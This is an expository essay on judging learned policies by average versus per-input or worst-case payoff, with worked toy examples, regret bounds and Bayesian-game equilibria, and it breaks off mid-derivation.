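# Judging a learned policy on each input or on its average over inputs

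## Scoring a policy on average, on each input and at its worst

In decision theory and machine learning, a policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every input. A hospital protocol that maps test results to treatments is a policy, and so is a language model that maps prompts to replies. We can judge a policy by averaging its results over the inputs it is likely to receive, or by checking whether it acts well on each input. Both methods often favor the same policy. But a policy with a very good average can still act terribly on a rare input, because that input barely affects the average.

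Much of the theory comes from the statistician Abraham Wald, who between 1939 and 1950 developed a general account of how to make decisions from data. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, restates it in modern notation. It centers on a function that maps each possible set of data to an action, which is a policy whose input is the data. Wald proposed that the planner choose this function before any data arrive and score it by its mean result over the data that might arrive.

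Policies that come out of machine learning make the choice of standard a practical matter. Training adjusts a model to lower its average loss over a large sample of inputs, and developers then test it by its average score on another sample. The person who uses it has one input. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, give the example of a student, Bob, who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. He knows that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks. That tells him roughly how often the model is right on questions of that sort, and it leaves open whether 42 is right. (Their own remedy is a model that proves each answer to a checking procedure.)

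### Payoffs, averages and minimums

Let $x$ stand for an input and $a$ for an action. The payoff $u(a,x)$ is a number for how good it is to take action $a$ on input $x$, and the loss is the same number with its sign reversed, so that a payoff of −20 is a loss of 20. A policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ on input $x$ with probability $\pi(a\mid x)$. Its payoff on that input is

$$U(\pi,x)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,u(a,x),$$

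which for a policy that never randomises is just the payoff of the one action it takes. The input distribution $p(x)$ gives the probability with which each input arrives, in testing or in use. The average criterion scores the policy by the sum

$$\bar U(\pi)=\sum_x p(x)\,U(\pi,x),$$

and the worst-case criterion scores it by the minimum

$$W(\pi)=\min_x U(\pi,x).$$

The second formula does not include the inputs' probabilities, so an input that arrives one time in a million counts as much as the most common one.

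Regret measures how far a policy's payoff falls short of the best possible. On a single input $x$, it is $r(\pi,x)=\max_a u(a,x)-U(\pi,x)$, the payoff the policy gives up by not taking the best action. Average regret is the highest average payoff that any available policy reaches, minus the policy's own average payoff.

Wald's worst case in statistics looks like $W$, but it is taken over "states of nature" rather than inputs. His planner does not know the true state, for instance whether a drug works, and the inputs are data that bear on it. In the formulas that Manski gives, the planner first averages the loss over the data that each state might produce (Wald called this mean loss "risk") and only then looks for the worst state. The minimum over inputs is closer to the worst-case analysis of algorithms, which bounds how badly an algorithm can perform on any input. *Beyond the Worst-Case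 Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* (2020) compares this to Murphy's Law, as if an adversary who knew the algorithm picked the input, and objects that the resulting predictions are often far too pessimistic and can rank algorithms wrongly. The average has a weakness too, because it depends on an input distribution. Roughgarden (2020), in *Distributional Analysis*, allows that this distribution may be no more than a metaphor for "non-pathological" inputs.

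### An assistant that may answer or refer

Suppose an assistant receives three kinds of request, A, B and C, and can either answer each request or refer it to a person. Most requests are A, where an answer is useful and a referral achieves nothing. For B, a referral is worth half as much as an answer. C requests are rare, and answering one does serious damage.

| Kind | Probability | Payoff of answering | Payoff of referring |
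|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.09 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.01 | −20 | 0 |

A policy that always answers has the average payoff $0.90\times1+0.09\times1+0.01\times(-20)=0.79$. A policy that answers A and B and refers C has $0.90\times1+0.09\times1+0.01\times0=0.99$. Two more policies are worth having in view:

| Policy | Average payoff | Worst payoff on any kind | Largest regret on any kind |
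|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 0.79 | −20 | 20 |
| Refer everything | 0.045 | 0 | 1 |
| Answer A, refer B and C | 0.945 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Answer A and B, refer C | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |

The average of 0.79 hides the large losses on requests of kind C. In a thousand requests, about ten are of kind C, and these lose 200 points, while the rest earn 990. The average doesn't look alarming because it is still about 80% of the best possible and far above what the assistant would get by referring everything. A tester who gave one mark for each request on which the assistant took the best action would record 99%, which hides even the size of the losses. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) keeps safety out of its overall reliability score because averaging would obscure an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining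 1%.

The worst-case column has a different defect. Three of the four policies tie at 0, including the nearly useless one that refers everything. No policy can score above 0 on C, so doing well on A and B can't raise the minimum. Regret does separate the three, because it compares a policy's score on each kind with the best possible score on that kind. The last policy in the table has the highest average and no regret on any kind. This is not a coincidence, but it depends on the assistant being able to tell the kinds apart.

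### What it means to act well on an input

The per-input criterion requires a policy to act well on each input. Acting well can mean choosing the best action given the information in the input, or keeping the loss below a fixed limit.

We first consider the best-action reading, supposing that the assistant cannot tell B from C. It then sees a single input, "B or C", which arrives with probability 0.10 and is B nine times in ten. Answering scores $0.9\times1+0.1\times(-20)=-1.1$ in expectation and referring scores $0.9\times0.5+0.1\times0=0.45$, so referring is the best action. Answering would have turned out better in nine cases out of ten, but the assistant had no way to know which nine. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) formalizes this with the "posterior expected loss" of an action, which is the average loss over everything the input leaves open, weighted by how probable each possibility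 is given the input. A policy acts well on the input if its action minimizes this expected loss.

The same reasoning yields a confidence threshold. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes scoring tests of language models with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-t/(1-t)$ for a mistake. If a model is right with probability $q$, its expected score from answering is $q-(1-q)\,t/(1-t)$, which is positive exactly when $q>t$. With a penalty of 9, the threshold $t$ is 0.9. The assistant faces the same sort of test when a request might be A or C. The penalty there is 20, so it should answer only if the probability of A is above 20/21, or about 95%.

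The standard for "best" can change a good deal with the choice of comparison class. In computer science, an algorithm is called instance-optimal if, on every input, it does at most a constant factor more work than the algorithm that does the least work on that input. No algorithm can meet this standard if every algorithm is allowed as a rival, since for any given input some algorithm outputs the right answer without doing any work. *Instance-Optimality in the Noisy Value-and Comparison-Model* (2018) therefore admits as rivals only algorithms that are probably correct on all inputs, which still have to do some work to check their answer.

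A fixed limit on the loss requires no comparison. Amit and colleagues count an output as good enough if its loss is at most some number λ. In their example, a user who wants to know how many primes there are up to a given integer may accept an answer that is off by no more than a constant. Their definition requires the loss to stay within λ with a certain probability over the input distribution, so it is still an average, but of passes and fails. As a per-input criterion, the limit would have to hold on every input.

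Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards while acting over many steps, has the same division in its safety constraints. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes cumulative constraints, which cap the sum or mean of a cost, from instantaneous ones, which must hold at each time step. A policy can satisfy a cumulative constraint despite a very high cost at one step if the cost is low at most others. For example, a car that keeps a safe distance on average may still hit something. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, consider constraints on every state essential for work such as autonomous driving.

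A policy can satisfy either reading and fail the other. If the limit for the assistant is a payoff of at least 0 on every kind, "refer everything" passes, although it takes the wrong action on 99% of requests. If the limit is 0.5, no policy passes, even one that always takes the best action, because no action on C pays more than 0. In the notation above, and as long as the input shows its kind, the best-action reading requires zero regret on every input, and the limit requires $W(\pi)\geq-\lambda$. With finitely many actions, some policy always meets the best-action requirement, but the limit may admit many policies or none. If it admits none, the designer learns that the assistant needs an option on C other than answering or referring.

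### Chance within an input and variation across inputs

So far the assistant has done the same thing each time it saw the same kind of request, but language models usually sample their replies, so what they do can vary. Amit and colleagues therefore treat a model as a randomised function whose output on a fixed input is a random variable. The payoff $U(\pi,x)$ is then a mean over runs.

Suppose the assistant answers A and B as before, but refers C only 95% of the time and answers it otherwise. Its expected payoff on C is $0.05\times(-20)=-1$, and its average over all requests falls from 0.99 to 0.98. Each individual request of kind C gets a payoff of either 0 or −20. Anyone who sets a limit on the loss therefore has to say whether it applies to the mean over runs or to every run. This policy would meet a limit of 1 on the mean, but would need a limit of 20 on every run.

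Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes the score on a test question as the model's mean score on that question plus a random part. By the law of total variance, the spread of scores $s$ then splits in two:

$$\mathrm{Var}(s)=\mathrm{Var}_x\big(\mathbb E[s\mid x]\big)+\mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{Var}(s\mid x)\big].$$

The first term is variation across inputs, because some questions are harder than others. The second is chance within an input.

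An average score doesn't show how much of the variance lies across inputs and how much lies within them. Suppose two models both score 90%, but the first is always right on 90% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, while the second is right with probability 0.9 on every question. The total variance is 0.09 for both, but it lies entirely across inputs for the first model and entirely within them for the second. Rabanser and colleagues note that accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on specific tasks from one that fails at random equally often. Their measure of consistency takes the success rate $\hat p$ on each task and averages $(2\hat p-1)^2$ over tasks, which gives 1 for the first model and 0.64 for the second. On a question drawn at random, the first model has a 90% chance of being right ten times in a row, and the second has about a 35% chance.

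Which model is preferable depends on how the user can work around its errors. If the user can recognise the tenth of the questions that the steady model gets wrong, they can safely use it on the rest. The erratic model can fail on any question, but a majority vote over three independent runs would raise its accuracy to about 97% on every question. The same vote would not improve the steady model.

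Real systems vary both between tasks and between runs of the same task. For one model that *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) examined, the variance between tasks was 0.143 and the variance within a task was 0.040. The model passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 of them every time. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent that operates desktop software ten times on each task. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks and all ten times on about 36%. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) finds that when two models are compared on the same questions, the difference between their scores typically varies more by chance than from question to question. The same questions tend to be hard for similar models, so much of the variation between questions cancels when one score is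 subtracted from the other.

Setting the sampling temperature to zero, so that the model always gives its most likely reply, can remove the variance within each question but increase the variance across questions. Miller gives an example in which the probability of a right answer on true/false questions is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance across questions is then 1/12, and the mean variance within a question is 1/6. At temperature zero, a question that the model got right 60% of the time becomes one it always gets right, and a question at 40% becomes one it always gets wrong. The average stays at one half and the variance within questions disappears, but the variance across questions triples to 1/4, and the model now gets half of the questions wrong on every run. For agents, temperature zero may not even make results repeatable. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tried it on three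 smaller models, and two became more reliable while the third became less so. OpenCUA, one of the two that improved, still succeeded on 26% of single runs but on only 18% of tasks in all three runs.

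## When the best average policy is also best on each input

The assistant's best policy on average, which answers A and B and refers C, also has no regret on any kind of request. A policy can be best both on average and on each input whenever the designer can choose the action for each input without changing the action for any other. The average payoff is then a sum with one term per input, and the designer can maximize each term separately.

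### The maximum of the average and the average of the maxima

Take finitely many inputs and actions. On any input $x$, the payoff $U(\pi,x)$ is a weighted mean of the payoffs of the single actions, so it is at most $\max_a u(a,x)$. Multiplying by $p(x)$ and adding up over inputs gives

$$\bar U(\pi)\le\sum_x p(x)\max_a u(a,x)$$

for every policy $\pi$, including those that randomise. A policy that takes a best action on every input reaches this ceiling. If that policy is available, then

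$$\max_\pi\sum_x p(x)\,U(\pi,x)=\sum_x p(x)\max_a u(a,x).$$

In words, the maximum of the average equals the average of the maxima. For the assistant, both sides equal 0.99.

So a policy that is best on every input has the best average. The converse takes one more step. Subtract the policy's own average from both sides of the identity. The left side becomes its average regret, which we call $e$, and the right side becomes a weighted sum of its regrets on single inputs:

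$$e=\sum_x p(x)\,r(\pi,x).$$

None of the terms is negative. If the policy has the best average, the sum is zero, so every term is zero, and $r(\pi,x)=0$ wherever $p(x)>0$. A policy with the best average is therefore best on every input of positive probability.

The input distribution does not affect which action is best on a given input. *Learning Optimal Distributionally Robust Individualized Treatment Rules*, a 2020 paper on choosing between two treatments for each patient, shows this with a formula. The treatments are coded as $+1$ and $-1$, and $C(X)$ is the benefit of the first over the second for a patient with characteristics $X$. For any non-negative weights $w(X)$, the weighted mean of $C(X)d(X)$ is largest when the rule $d$ matches the sign of $C(X)$. A hospital whose patients become older on average would not need a new rule if the old one was right for each patient and the benefits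 for each type of patient stayed the same.

We can also exchange the maximum and the average when there are infinitely many inputs, under technical conditions. The main condition is that the class of policies is "decomposable", meaning that for any two policies in the class, the class also contains a policy that follows one of them on some set of inputs and the other everywhere else. *Foundations of Multistage Stochastic Programming* (2021) proves the exchange by combining policies in this way. From $n$ candidate policies, it builds one that does as well on each input as the best of the $n$ does on that input, and then lets $n$ grow. *Interchange Rules for Integral Functions* (2023) derives conditions for more general spaces. *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning* (2021) uses the same theorem to replace a minimisation over a whole class of functions with a separate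 minimisation at each point.

### Planning in advance or waiting for the data

Statisticians know this result as the equivalence of two ways of analysing a decision. *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 2000; first published in the 1960s) treats them as the two basic modes of analysis. In the normal form, the analyst compares complete plans, each specifying an action for every possible result. In the extensive form, the analyst first observes the data and then looks for the best action given that result.

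Let $\theta$ be the unknown state, $\rho(\theta)$ its prior probability, $f(x\mid\theta)$ the probability of data $x$ in that state, and $L(\theta,a)$ the loss from action $a$. For a policy that takes action $\pi(x)$ on data $x$, the expected loss is

$$\sum_\theta\rho(\theta)\sum_x f(x\mid\theta)\,L(\theta,\pi(x))=\sum_x m(x)\sum_\theta\rho(\theta\mid x)\,L(\theta,\pi(x)),$$

where $m(x)=\sum_\theta\rho(\theta)f(x\mid\theta)$ is the overall probability of the data and $\rho(\theta\mid x)$ is the probability of the state after seeing them. The two sides contain the same terms in a different order. On the left, the inner sum is Wald's risk, which the prior then weights. On the right, the inner sum is the posterior expected loss of the action on data $x$. It involves only that action, so we can minimise it separately for each $x$.

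Textbooks usually state the direction that is useful for calculation. Evans (2026), in *Theory of Statistical Inference*, proves that a rule that minimises the posterior loss for each $x$ is a Bayes rule, which has the smallest expected loss under the prior. The converse, that a Bayes rule minimises the posterior loss for each $x$, follows from the argument about non-negative regrets, but only for $x$ with positive probability.

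*Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2011) contains an example small enough to solve both ways. A walker must decide whether to carry a waterproof. With it, the day is worth 10 in rain and 15 in dry weather. Without it, the day is worth 5 in rain and 20 in dry weather. A newspaper with a weather forecast costs 1. The paper leaves the probabilities open, so suppose that the chance of rain is 50% and that either forecast is right 80% of the time.

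In the extensive form, the walker who has bought the paper reads it before choosing. If it forecasts rain, carrying the waterproof is worth $0.8\times9+0.2\times14=10$ and going without is worth $0.8\times4+0.2\times19=7$. If it forecasts dry weather, carrying the waterproof is worth 13 and going without is worth 16. The best actions are therefore worth 10 and 16, an average of 13. In the normal form, the walker compares four plans before reading the paper. Always carrying the waterproof averages 11.5, never carrying it also averages 11.5, following the forecast averages 13, and doing the opposite averages 10. In both forms, the best plan is to buy the paper and follow the forecast, since a walker without the paper can average at most 12.5.

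The extensive form needs far less work. With two actions and 20 possible inputs, there are $2^{20}$ deterministic plans, more than a million, but only 40 input-action pairs to evaluate.

### What the equivalence assumes

The splicing condition lets the designer choose an action freely for each input, so the policy that takes the best action on every input is available. The proof also uses a single prior. The designer scores the plan with this prior, then updates it on the input to determine the best action. If the designer instead holds several priors and guards against the worst of them, the plan and the later choice may disagree.

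Expected utility is needed because it makes the score a sum of separate terms, one for each input. Suppose instead that a planner scores policies by their mean payoff minus four times the variance. Two inputs are equally likely. The first pays 0 whatever the policy does, and on the second the policy can take either 1 or 0. Taking 1 gives a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, for a score of −0.5, while taking 0 gives a score of 0. The planner therefore prefers 0 in advance, even though 1 is better once the second input has arrived and no variance remains.

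Huntley and Troffaes study which methods of choice give the same answer in a part of a problem as in the whole. In one of their examples, a person rules out an option only if another is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. Suppose there are two states, and X yields 1 in both, Y yields 0 in one and 3 in the other, and Z yields 2 in both. If only X and Y are on offer, both are acceptable because neither rules out the other. But if Z was available at an earlier stage, a plan made then excludes X, even though X would be acceptable later, when only X and Y remain. They prove that the answers agree only if three conditions hold. The two substantive conditions are that the options can be ranked from best to worst, with ties allowed, and that the ranking of options under one event does not depend on what would have happened under another. Maximising expected utility meets both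 of these conditions.

The environment must also respond only to the policy's actions, not to the policy itself. That is, $u(a,x)$ depends only on the action and the input, and $p(x)$ is the same for every policy. This condition fails, for example, if someone predicts the policy's action on one input and uses the prediction to set the payoffs on another. Game theory has a version of the equivalence in which each player's private type takes the place of the input.

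Finally, the input must have positive probability. Suppose no C requests arrive and A makes up the missing 1%. "Answer everything" and "answer A and B, refer C" then both average exactly 1, so the average doesn't favor referring C. With continuous inputs, such as sensor readings, each individual input typically has probability zero, so having the best average can at most guarantee that a policy is optimal on almost every input.

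Zero probabilities are common in training, because any prompt missing from the training sample has zero weight in the training average. If a designer could choose the action for each prompt freely, a perfect score on the sample would not determine the actions on any other prompt. Learned policies extend to new prompts only because the same parameters produce the replies to all prompts, which prevents the designer from choosing each action separately.

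### A policy that must treat every request alike

Suppose now that the assistant has to treat every request the same way. Answering everything gives an average of 0.79, and referring everything gives 0.045. If it answers with probability $q$ and refers otherwise, its average is $0.045+0.745q$, which is highest at $q=1$. The best average policy in this class therefore answers everything and has a regret of 20 on each request of kind C.

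Neither policy is best on every input, since answering is better on A and B and referring is better on C. The average weights each input by its probability. Switching from answering to referring would gain $0.01\times20=0.20$ on C and lose $0.90\times1+0.09\times0.5=0.945$ on A and B, so answering has the higher average.

Here the assistant could see how the requests differ, but the rules it may follow are limited, so the remedy is a larger class of policies. An assistant that cannot tell the kinds of request apart receives them all as the same input, and it needs more information instead.

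Regret also depends on what the policy is compared with. Compared with the best policy in its class, "answer everything" has an average regret of zero. Compared with the best action on each input, its average regret is $0.99-0.79=0.20$. Chen and You (2026), in *Policy Learning with Network-Shaping Assignments*, call this kind of gap "policy-class approximation error". One of their examples is a teacher who chooses a seating chart to raise achievement through friendships. The best unrestricted policy picks a separate chart for each classroom, but a class of 20 students has 654,729,075 possible pairings, and past data cover very few of them. Chen and You therefore also study rules that score pairs of students with one set of coefficients for all classrooms. Such a rule is much easier to learn, but it may seat some classrooms worse than a separate choice would.

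In reinforcement learning, the usual definition of "optimal" can fail when the class of policies is restricted. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, point out that researchers normally call a policy optimal if it does at least as well as every other policy from every state. With function approximation, where one limited set of parameters has to cover all states, one policy may be better than another in some states and worse in others, so there may be no policy that meets this definition. The designer then has to choose how to weigh the states. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) describes two ways to do this for restricted policies, using either the worst case or the expectation over a distribution of starting points.

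As a result, the best policy now depends on the input distribution. Keep B at 9% and let the share of C be $c$, with A making up the rest. Answering everything averages $1-21c$ and referring everything still averages 0.045, so the best policy in the class changes when $c$ passes about 4.5%. If the policy could choose freely on each input, the best one would refer C and answer the rest, whatever the value of $c$. *Learning Optimal Distributionally Robust Individualized Treatment Rules* addresses this problem in cases where a restricted treatment rule that is best for the patients in a trial may not be best for the patients who later receive it.

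### How a learned policy comes to be restricted

Several features of training can produce a milder version of the same trade-off in language models, even though nothing requires them to treat every request alike. One is limited capacity. A model that can't store everything lowers its average loss most by storing what comes up often. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, compare this to packing a knapsack. They trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies, whose facts are easy to count. In their theory, using one bit of capacity for these facts lowers the average loss by $r\,p$, where $r$ is the share of biographies in the mix and $p$ is the frequency of each fact among them. Using that bit for web text lowers the average loss by $(1-r)$ times the amount that one more bit would lower the loss on web text. As long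 as the reduction from web text is larger, the optimal model stores none of the biographies.

The experiments showed something close to this. When biographies made up 20% of the text, a model of 70 million parameters had near-zero accuracy on them even after training on each one about 3,000 times. A model of 410 million parameters learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies. More surprisingly, accuracy rose to about 37% when Gu and colleagues kept only half of the biographies, so that each appeared more often.

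Larger models can store rarer facts. In a further experiment, the frequency a fact needed to be stored was inversely proportional to model size to the power 1.15, so doubling the size cut the required frequency by a factor of about 2.2. The required frequency never reaches zero, however large the model. The experiments used small models and very uniform facts, and Gu and colleagues expect less abrupt changes with more varied material. But the incentive to neglect rare cases is general. If C requests arrive one time in a hundred, learning to recognise them is worth 0.20 on average. At one in a million, it is worth 0.00002, and almost any other use of the capacity would raise the average more.

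Shared parameters create conflicts even where storage is not the problem. For example, a policy might have a single adjustable number $\theta$ and two inputs. The common input has probability 0.99 and loss $(\theta-1)^2$, and the rare one has loss $(\theta+1)^2$. Choosing $\theta$ separately for each input would bring both losses to zero. With one shared $\theta$, the average loss is smallest at $\theta=0.98$, where it is about 0.04. The loss is then 0.0004 on the common input and 3.92 on the rare one. A real network has billions of parameters and can often fit both inputs, so how much of this conflict remains is an empirical question.

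Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) offer some evidence in *Every Sample Counts*, where they compared a constraint on the average with a separate constraint for each training example, using small language models in three tasks. When the models ranked search results, the mean constraint loss over the worst 5% of test examples was 120 with the average constraint and 2.4 with separate ones. In the safety task, the corresponding losses were 0.31 and 0.09. Tightening the average constraint barely affected the worst cases, because training mostly improved examples that were already easy.

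The same results suggest that some of the damage on hard inputs came from the training method, rather than from a trade-off forced by shared parameters, and that a better method removed it. A limit is harder to meet on every example than on average, so the stricter requirement should reduce performance on the main objective. Yet in the ranking and safety tasks, the models with separate constraints did better on the main objective as well. (In the third task, choosing when to call a software tool, they did slightly worse, within the margin of error.) If the limits were comparable, the models trained with an average constraint had not reached the best average that their architecture allowed.

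Theory gives little assurance that training will find the best average policy in a restricted class. *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (2026) notes that a standard method, which improves a policy in small steps, can stop at a poor policy even in simple examples. Most guarantees assume that the class contains a near-optimal policy. A related problem affects classifiers, which developers usually train on a convenient substitute for the error rate. According to *Constrained Classification and Policy Learning* (2021), when the class lacks the ideal classifier, most such substitutes no longer lead to the best available classifier, however much data there is.

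A shared budget links inputs in another way. Qiu, Carone and Luedtke (2022), in *Individualized treatment rules under stochastic treatment cost constraints*, look for the treatment rule with the best mean outcome when total cost is limited. *Optimal regimes with limited resources* (2024) considers a group with a limit on how many people can be treated. A natural rule ranks the patients and treats the highest-ranked first, so whether one patient gets treatment depends on who else is in the group.

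Suppose the staff can take referrals for only 0.5% of requests. The assistant's best policy is then to refer half of the C requests to a person and answer the other half, at a loss of 20 each, which lowers the average payoff from 0.99 to 0.89. We can go back to choosing separately for each input if we replace the limit with a penalty that subtracts 20 from the payoff of every referral. Referring a C request then has the same payoff as answering it, and answering is clearly better on every other request. The policy is therefore best on each input at these adjusted payoffs, although at the original payoffs it has large regret on half of the C requests.

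Safety training can contain a budget of this kind without anyone intending it. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that give every reply a cost, count a reply as safe if its cost is zero or less, and require the average cost to be at most zero. A model with a cost of −10 on one prompt and 5 on another passes, with an average of −2.5, although its second reply is unsafe. The paper calls this "safety compensation". In one experiment, a model already met the average limit while nearly half of its replies were unsafe, and further training under that limit made it no safer. The paper's own method replaces each cost with $\max(\text{cost},0)$, so that very safe replies earn no credit, and this reduced the number of unsafe replies. As with regret, an average of non-negative terms is zero only if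 every term with positive weight is zero.

### When the average is only nearly the best

Real policies rarely have an average regret of exactly zero. Let $e$ again be the average regret measured against the best action on each input. Since $e$ is a sum of non-negative terms $p(x)\,r(\pi,x)$, no single term can exceed it, and so

$$r(\pi,x)\le\frac{e}{p(x)}.$$

A second bound concerns how many inputs can go badly. If a share $s$ of inputs, counted by probability, have regret of at least $d$, they contribute at least $s\,d$ to the average. Therefore

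$$\Pr\big(r(\pi,x)\ge d\big)\le\frac{e}{d}.$$

This is Markov's inequality. "Answer everything" meets both bounds exactly. Its average regret is 0.20, so its regret on C can be at most $0.20/0.01=20$, and at most 1% of requests can have a regret of 20 or more.

Now take a much better policy, with $e=0.001$, and an input that arrives one time in a million. The regret on that input can be as high as $0.001/0.000001=1000$. The limits on the share of inputs are more useful:

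| Regret of at least | Largest possible share of inputs |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 0.005%, or one in 20,000 |
| 1000 | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

If no action can lose more than 20, as with the assistant, a limit of 1000 doesn't restrict what the policy does on the rare input. The policy could do as badly as possible there and add only 0.00002 to its average regret. It could do the same on 50 such inputs and, with no regret elsewhere, still have an average regret of 0.001. Guaranteeing a regret of at most 1 on an input this rare would require an average regret of at most one in a million.

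The bound on a single input gets weaker as the number of possible inputs grows. A language model can receive so many different prompts that nearly all of them have a tiny probability, which makes $e/p(x)$ too large to be useful for them. The bound on shares does not depend on the number of prompts. It also limits frequency and severity together, whereas a requirement to stay within a limit on, say, 99.9% of inputs allows violations of any size on the rest, as Hounie and colleagues observe.

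Both bounds hold for the distribution that produced the average. If the one-in-a-million input makes up one in a thousand requests after release, a regret of 20 on it adds 0.02 to the average regret, 20 times the figure measured before release.

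## Equilibrium before and after players learn their types

In a game, the payoff of an action also depends on what other players do, and they may know things that the player doesn't. In 1967 John Harsanyi found a way to analyse such games by giving each player a type, which stands for everything that player privately knows. In an auction, for example, a bidder's type may be what the item is worth to that bidder. Harsanyi supposed that chance draws the types from a distribution known to everyone, called the common prior. As Bolt, Hedges and Zahn point out in *Bayesian open games* (2019), game theorists can then treat missing information much like the deal in poker.

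A player's policy in such a "Bayesian game" assigns an action to each of its types, so the type is the player's input. We can again judge the policy on its average over types or on each type separately.

### Payoffs at three stages

Let $t=(t_1,\dots,t_n)$ list the types of all $n$ players, and let $t_{-i}$ list the types of everyone except player $i$. The prior gives each list a probability $P(t)$. If the players follow the policies $\pi=(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)$, they take the actions $\pi(t)=(\pi_1(t_1),\dots,\pi_n(t_n))$, and player $i$ receives the ex post payoff

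$$u_i(\pi(t),t).$$

A player who knows only its own type has to average over the types of the others. This gives the interim payoff

$$U_i(\pi\mid t_i)=\sum_{t_{-i}}P(t_{-i}\mid t_i)\,u_i(\pi(t),t).$$

Before any player knows its type, the average runs over all types, and the ex ante payoff is

$$U_i(\pi)=\sum_t P(t)\,u_i(\pi(t),t)=\sum_{t_i}P(t_i)\,U_i(\pi\mid t_i).$$

Policies are in equilibrium if no player can gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. In an ex ante equilibrium, no player can raise $U_i(\pi)$. In an interim equilibrium, no player can raise $U_i(\pi\mid t_i)$ for any of its types. In an ex post equilibrium, no player can raise $u_i(\pi(t),t)$ for any combination of types. Much of the literature calls the ex ante version a Harsanyi equilibrium and the interim version a Bayesian equilibrium.

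Brown University's course notes *Bayesian Games* (2025) contain a small game, retold here as a choice of where to have lunch. Ann and Ben each choose between a café and a diner without talking to each other. Ann has two possible types. Wherever Ben goes, one type gets 1 point more at the diner than at the café, and the other gets 1 point more at the café. Ben gets points only if he meets Ann. If he is a café-lover, he gets 2 points for meeting her at the café and 1 at the diner. If he is a diner-lover, he gets 1 at the café and 2 at the diner. The notes give no probabilities, so we assume that each player is equally likely to be either type, independently of the other.

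Ann goes where she prefers. If Ben is a café-lover, the café is worth $0.5\times2=1$ to him and the diner $0.5\times1=0.5$, so he goes to the café. By the same calculation, a diner-loving Ben goes to the diner. Following his own taste is also his best policy before he learns his type, with an average payoff of 1. Always going to the same place averages 0.75, and going against his taste averages 0.5.

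### Why the first two equilibria coincide

Suppose there are finitely many types, all with positive probability. If no type can gain by changing its action, then no change of policy can raise the average over types, so every interim equilibrium is an ex ante equilibrium.

For the converse, suppose that some type $t_i$ could gain $g>0$ by switching to another action. If player $i$'s policy changes only at that type, its other types earn the same as before, because the other players' actions depend only on their own types and so do not respond to the change. Player $i$'s ex ante payoff therefore rises by $P(t_i)\,g$, which is positive, so the original policies were not an ex ante equilibrium. This is the single-agent argument about separate inputs, applied to one player at a time with the other players' policies fixed.

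A valid proof has to consider a change of policy at a single type. Brown University's proof instead treats each type's expected payoff as a constant and moves it outside the average over types. That step is invalid because one policy can have a higher average than another and still do worse at some types. The conclusion is correct, though, because in an ex ante equilibrium no player can gain on average from any change of policy, including a change at only one type.

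Harsanyi also proved that such an equilibrium exists whenever the sets of players, types and actions are finite and players may randomise. According to *Equilibria existence in Bayesian games* (Hellman and Levy, 2021), some researchers came to regard the ex ante stage as only an analytical device, given both results. On this view, players only ever face the interim situation.

### Zero probabilities, continuous types and differing priors

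A type with probability zero, like an input that never arrives, adds nothing to the average payoff, so an ex ante equilibrium can assign it a terrible action. The type's interim payoff is undefined until someone specifies its beliefs, because the formula for $P(t_{-i}\mid t_i)$ divides zero by zero.

With a continuum of types, such as costs that can take any value between 0 and 1, each type may have probability zero. An exact ex ante equilibrium then guarantees a best action at every type except possibly a set of types with total probability zero. Jacobovic, Levy and Solan (2026), in *Bayesian games with nested information*, include this exception in their definition of interim equilibrium. In an earlier paper, *Bayesian games with nested information*, Jacobovic and Solan (2024) note that the classical definition allows no exceptions.

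Continuity can remove the difference between the two equilibria. If policies and payoffs vary continuously with the type, an action that raises a player's payoff at one type also raises it at nearby types, and these together have positive probability if the distribution covers the whole range. *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution* (Tao and Xu, 2026) uses this argument to show that the two equilibria agree at every type when policies are continuous. The proof doesn't require players to score a policy by its average over types. It works for any score that improves whenever the policy does better on a set of types with positive probability and no worse elsewhere. The mean loss over the worst 5% of types doesn't meet this condition, because a player could lose payoff on many of the other types without changing the score.

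Without a common prior, players may hold beliefs about one another that no single distribution could produce. Interim equilibrium still makes sense, because it requires only a belief about the others for each type. The ex ante payoff is harder to define, since nothing says how likely a player's own types are. Kojevnikov and Song (2025), in *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors*, get round this with an artificial prior, under which all types are independent. With finitely many types, we can choose any positive weights $w_j(t_j)$ for the types of each player $j$. Let $w(t)$ be the product of all these weights, $w_{-i}(t_{-i})$ the product for everyone except $i$, and $\eta_i(t_{-i}\mid t_i)$ the belief of player $i$'s type $t_i$. Then

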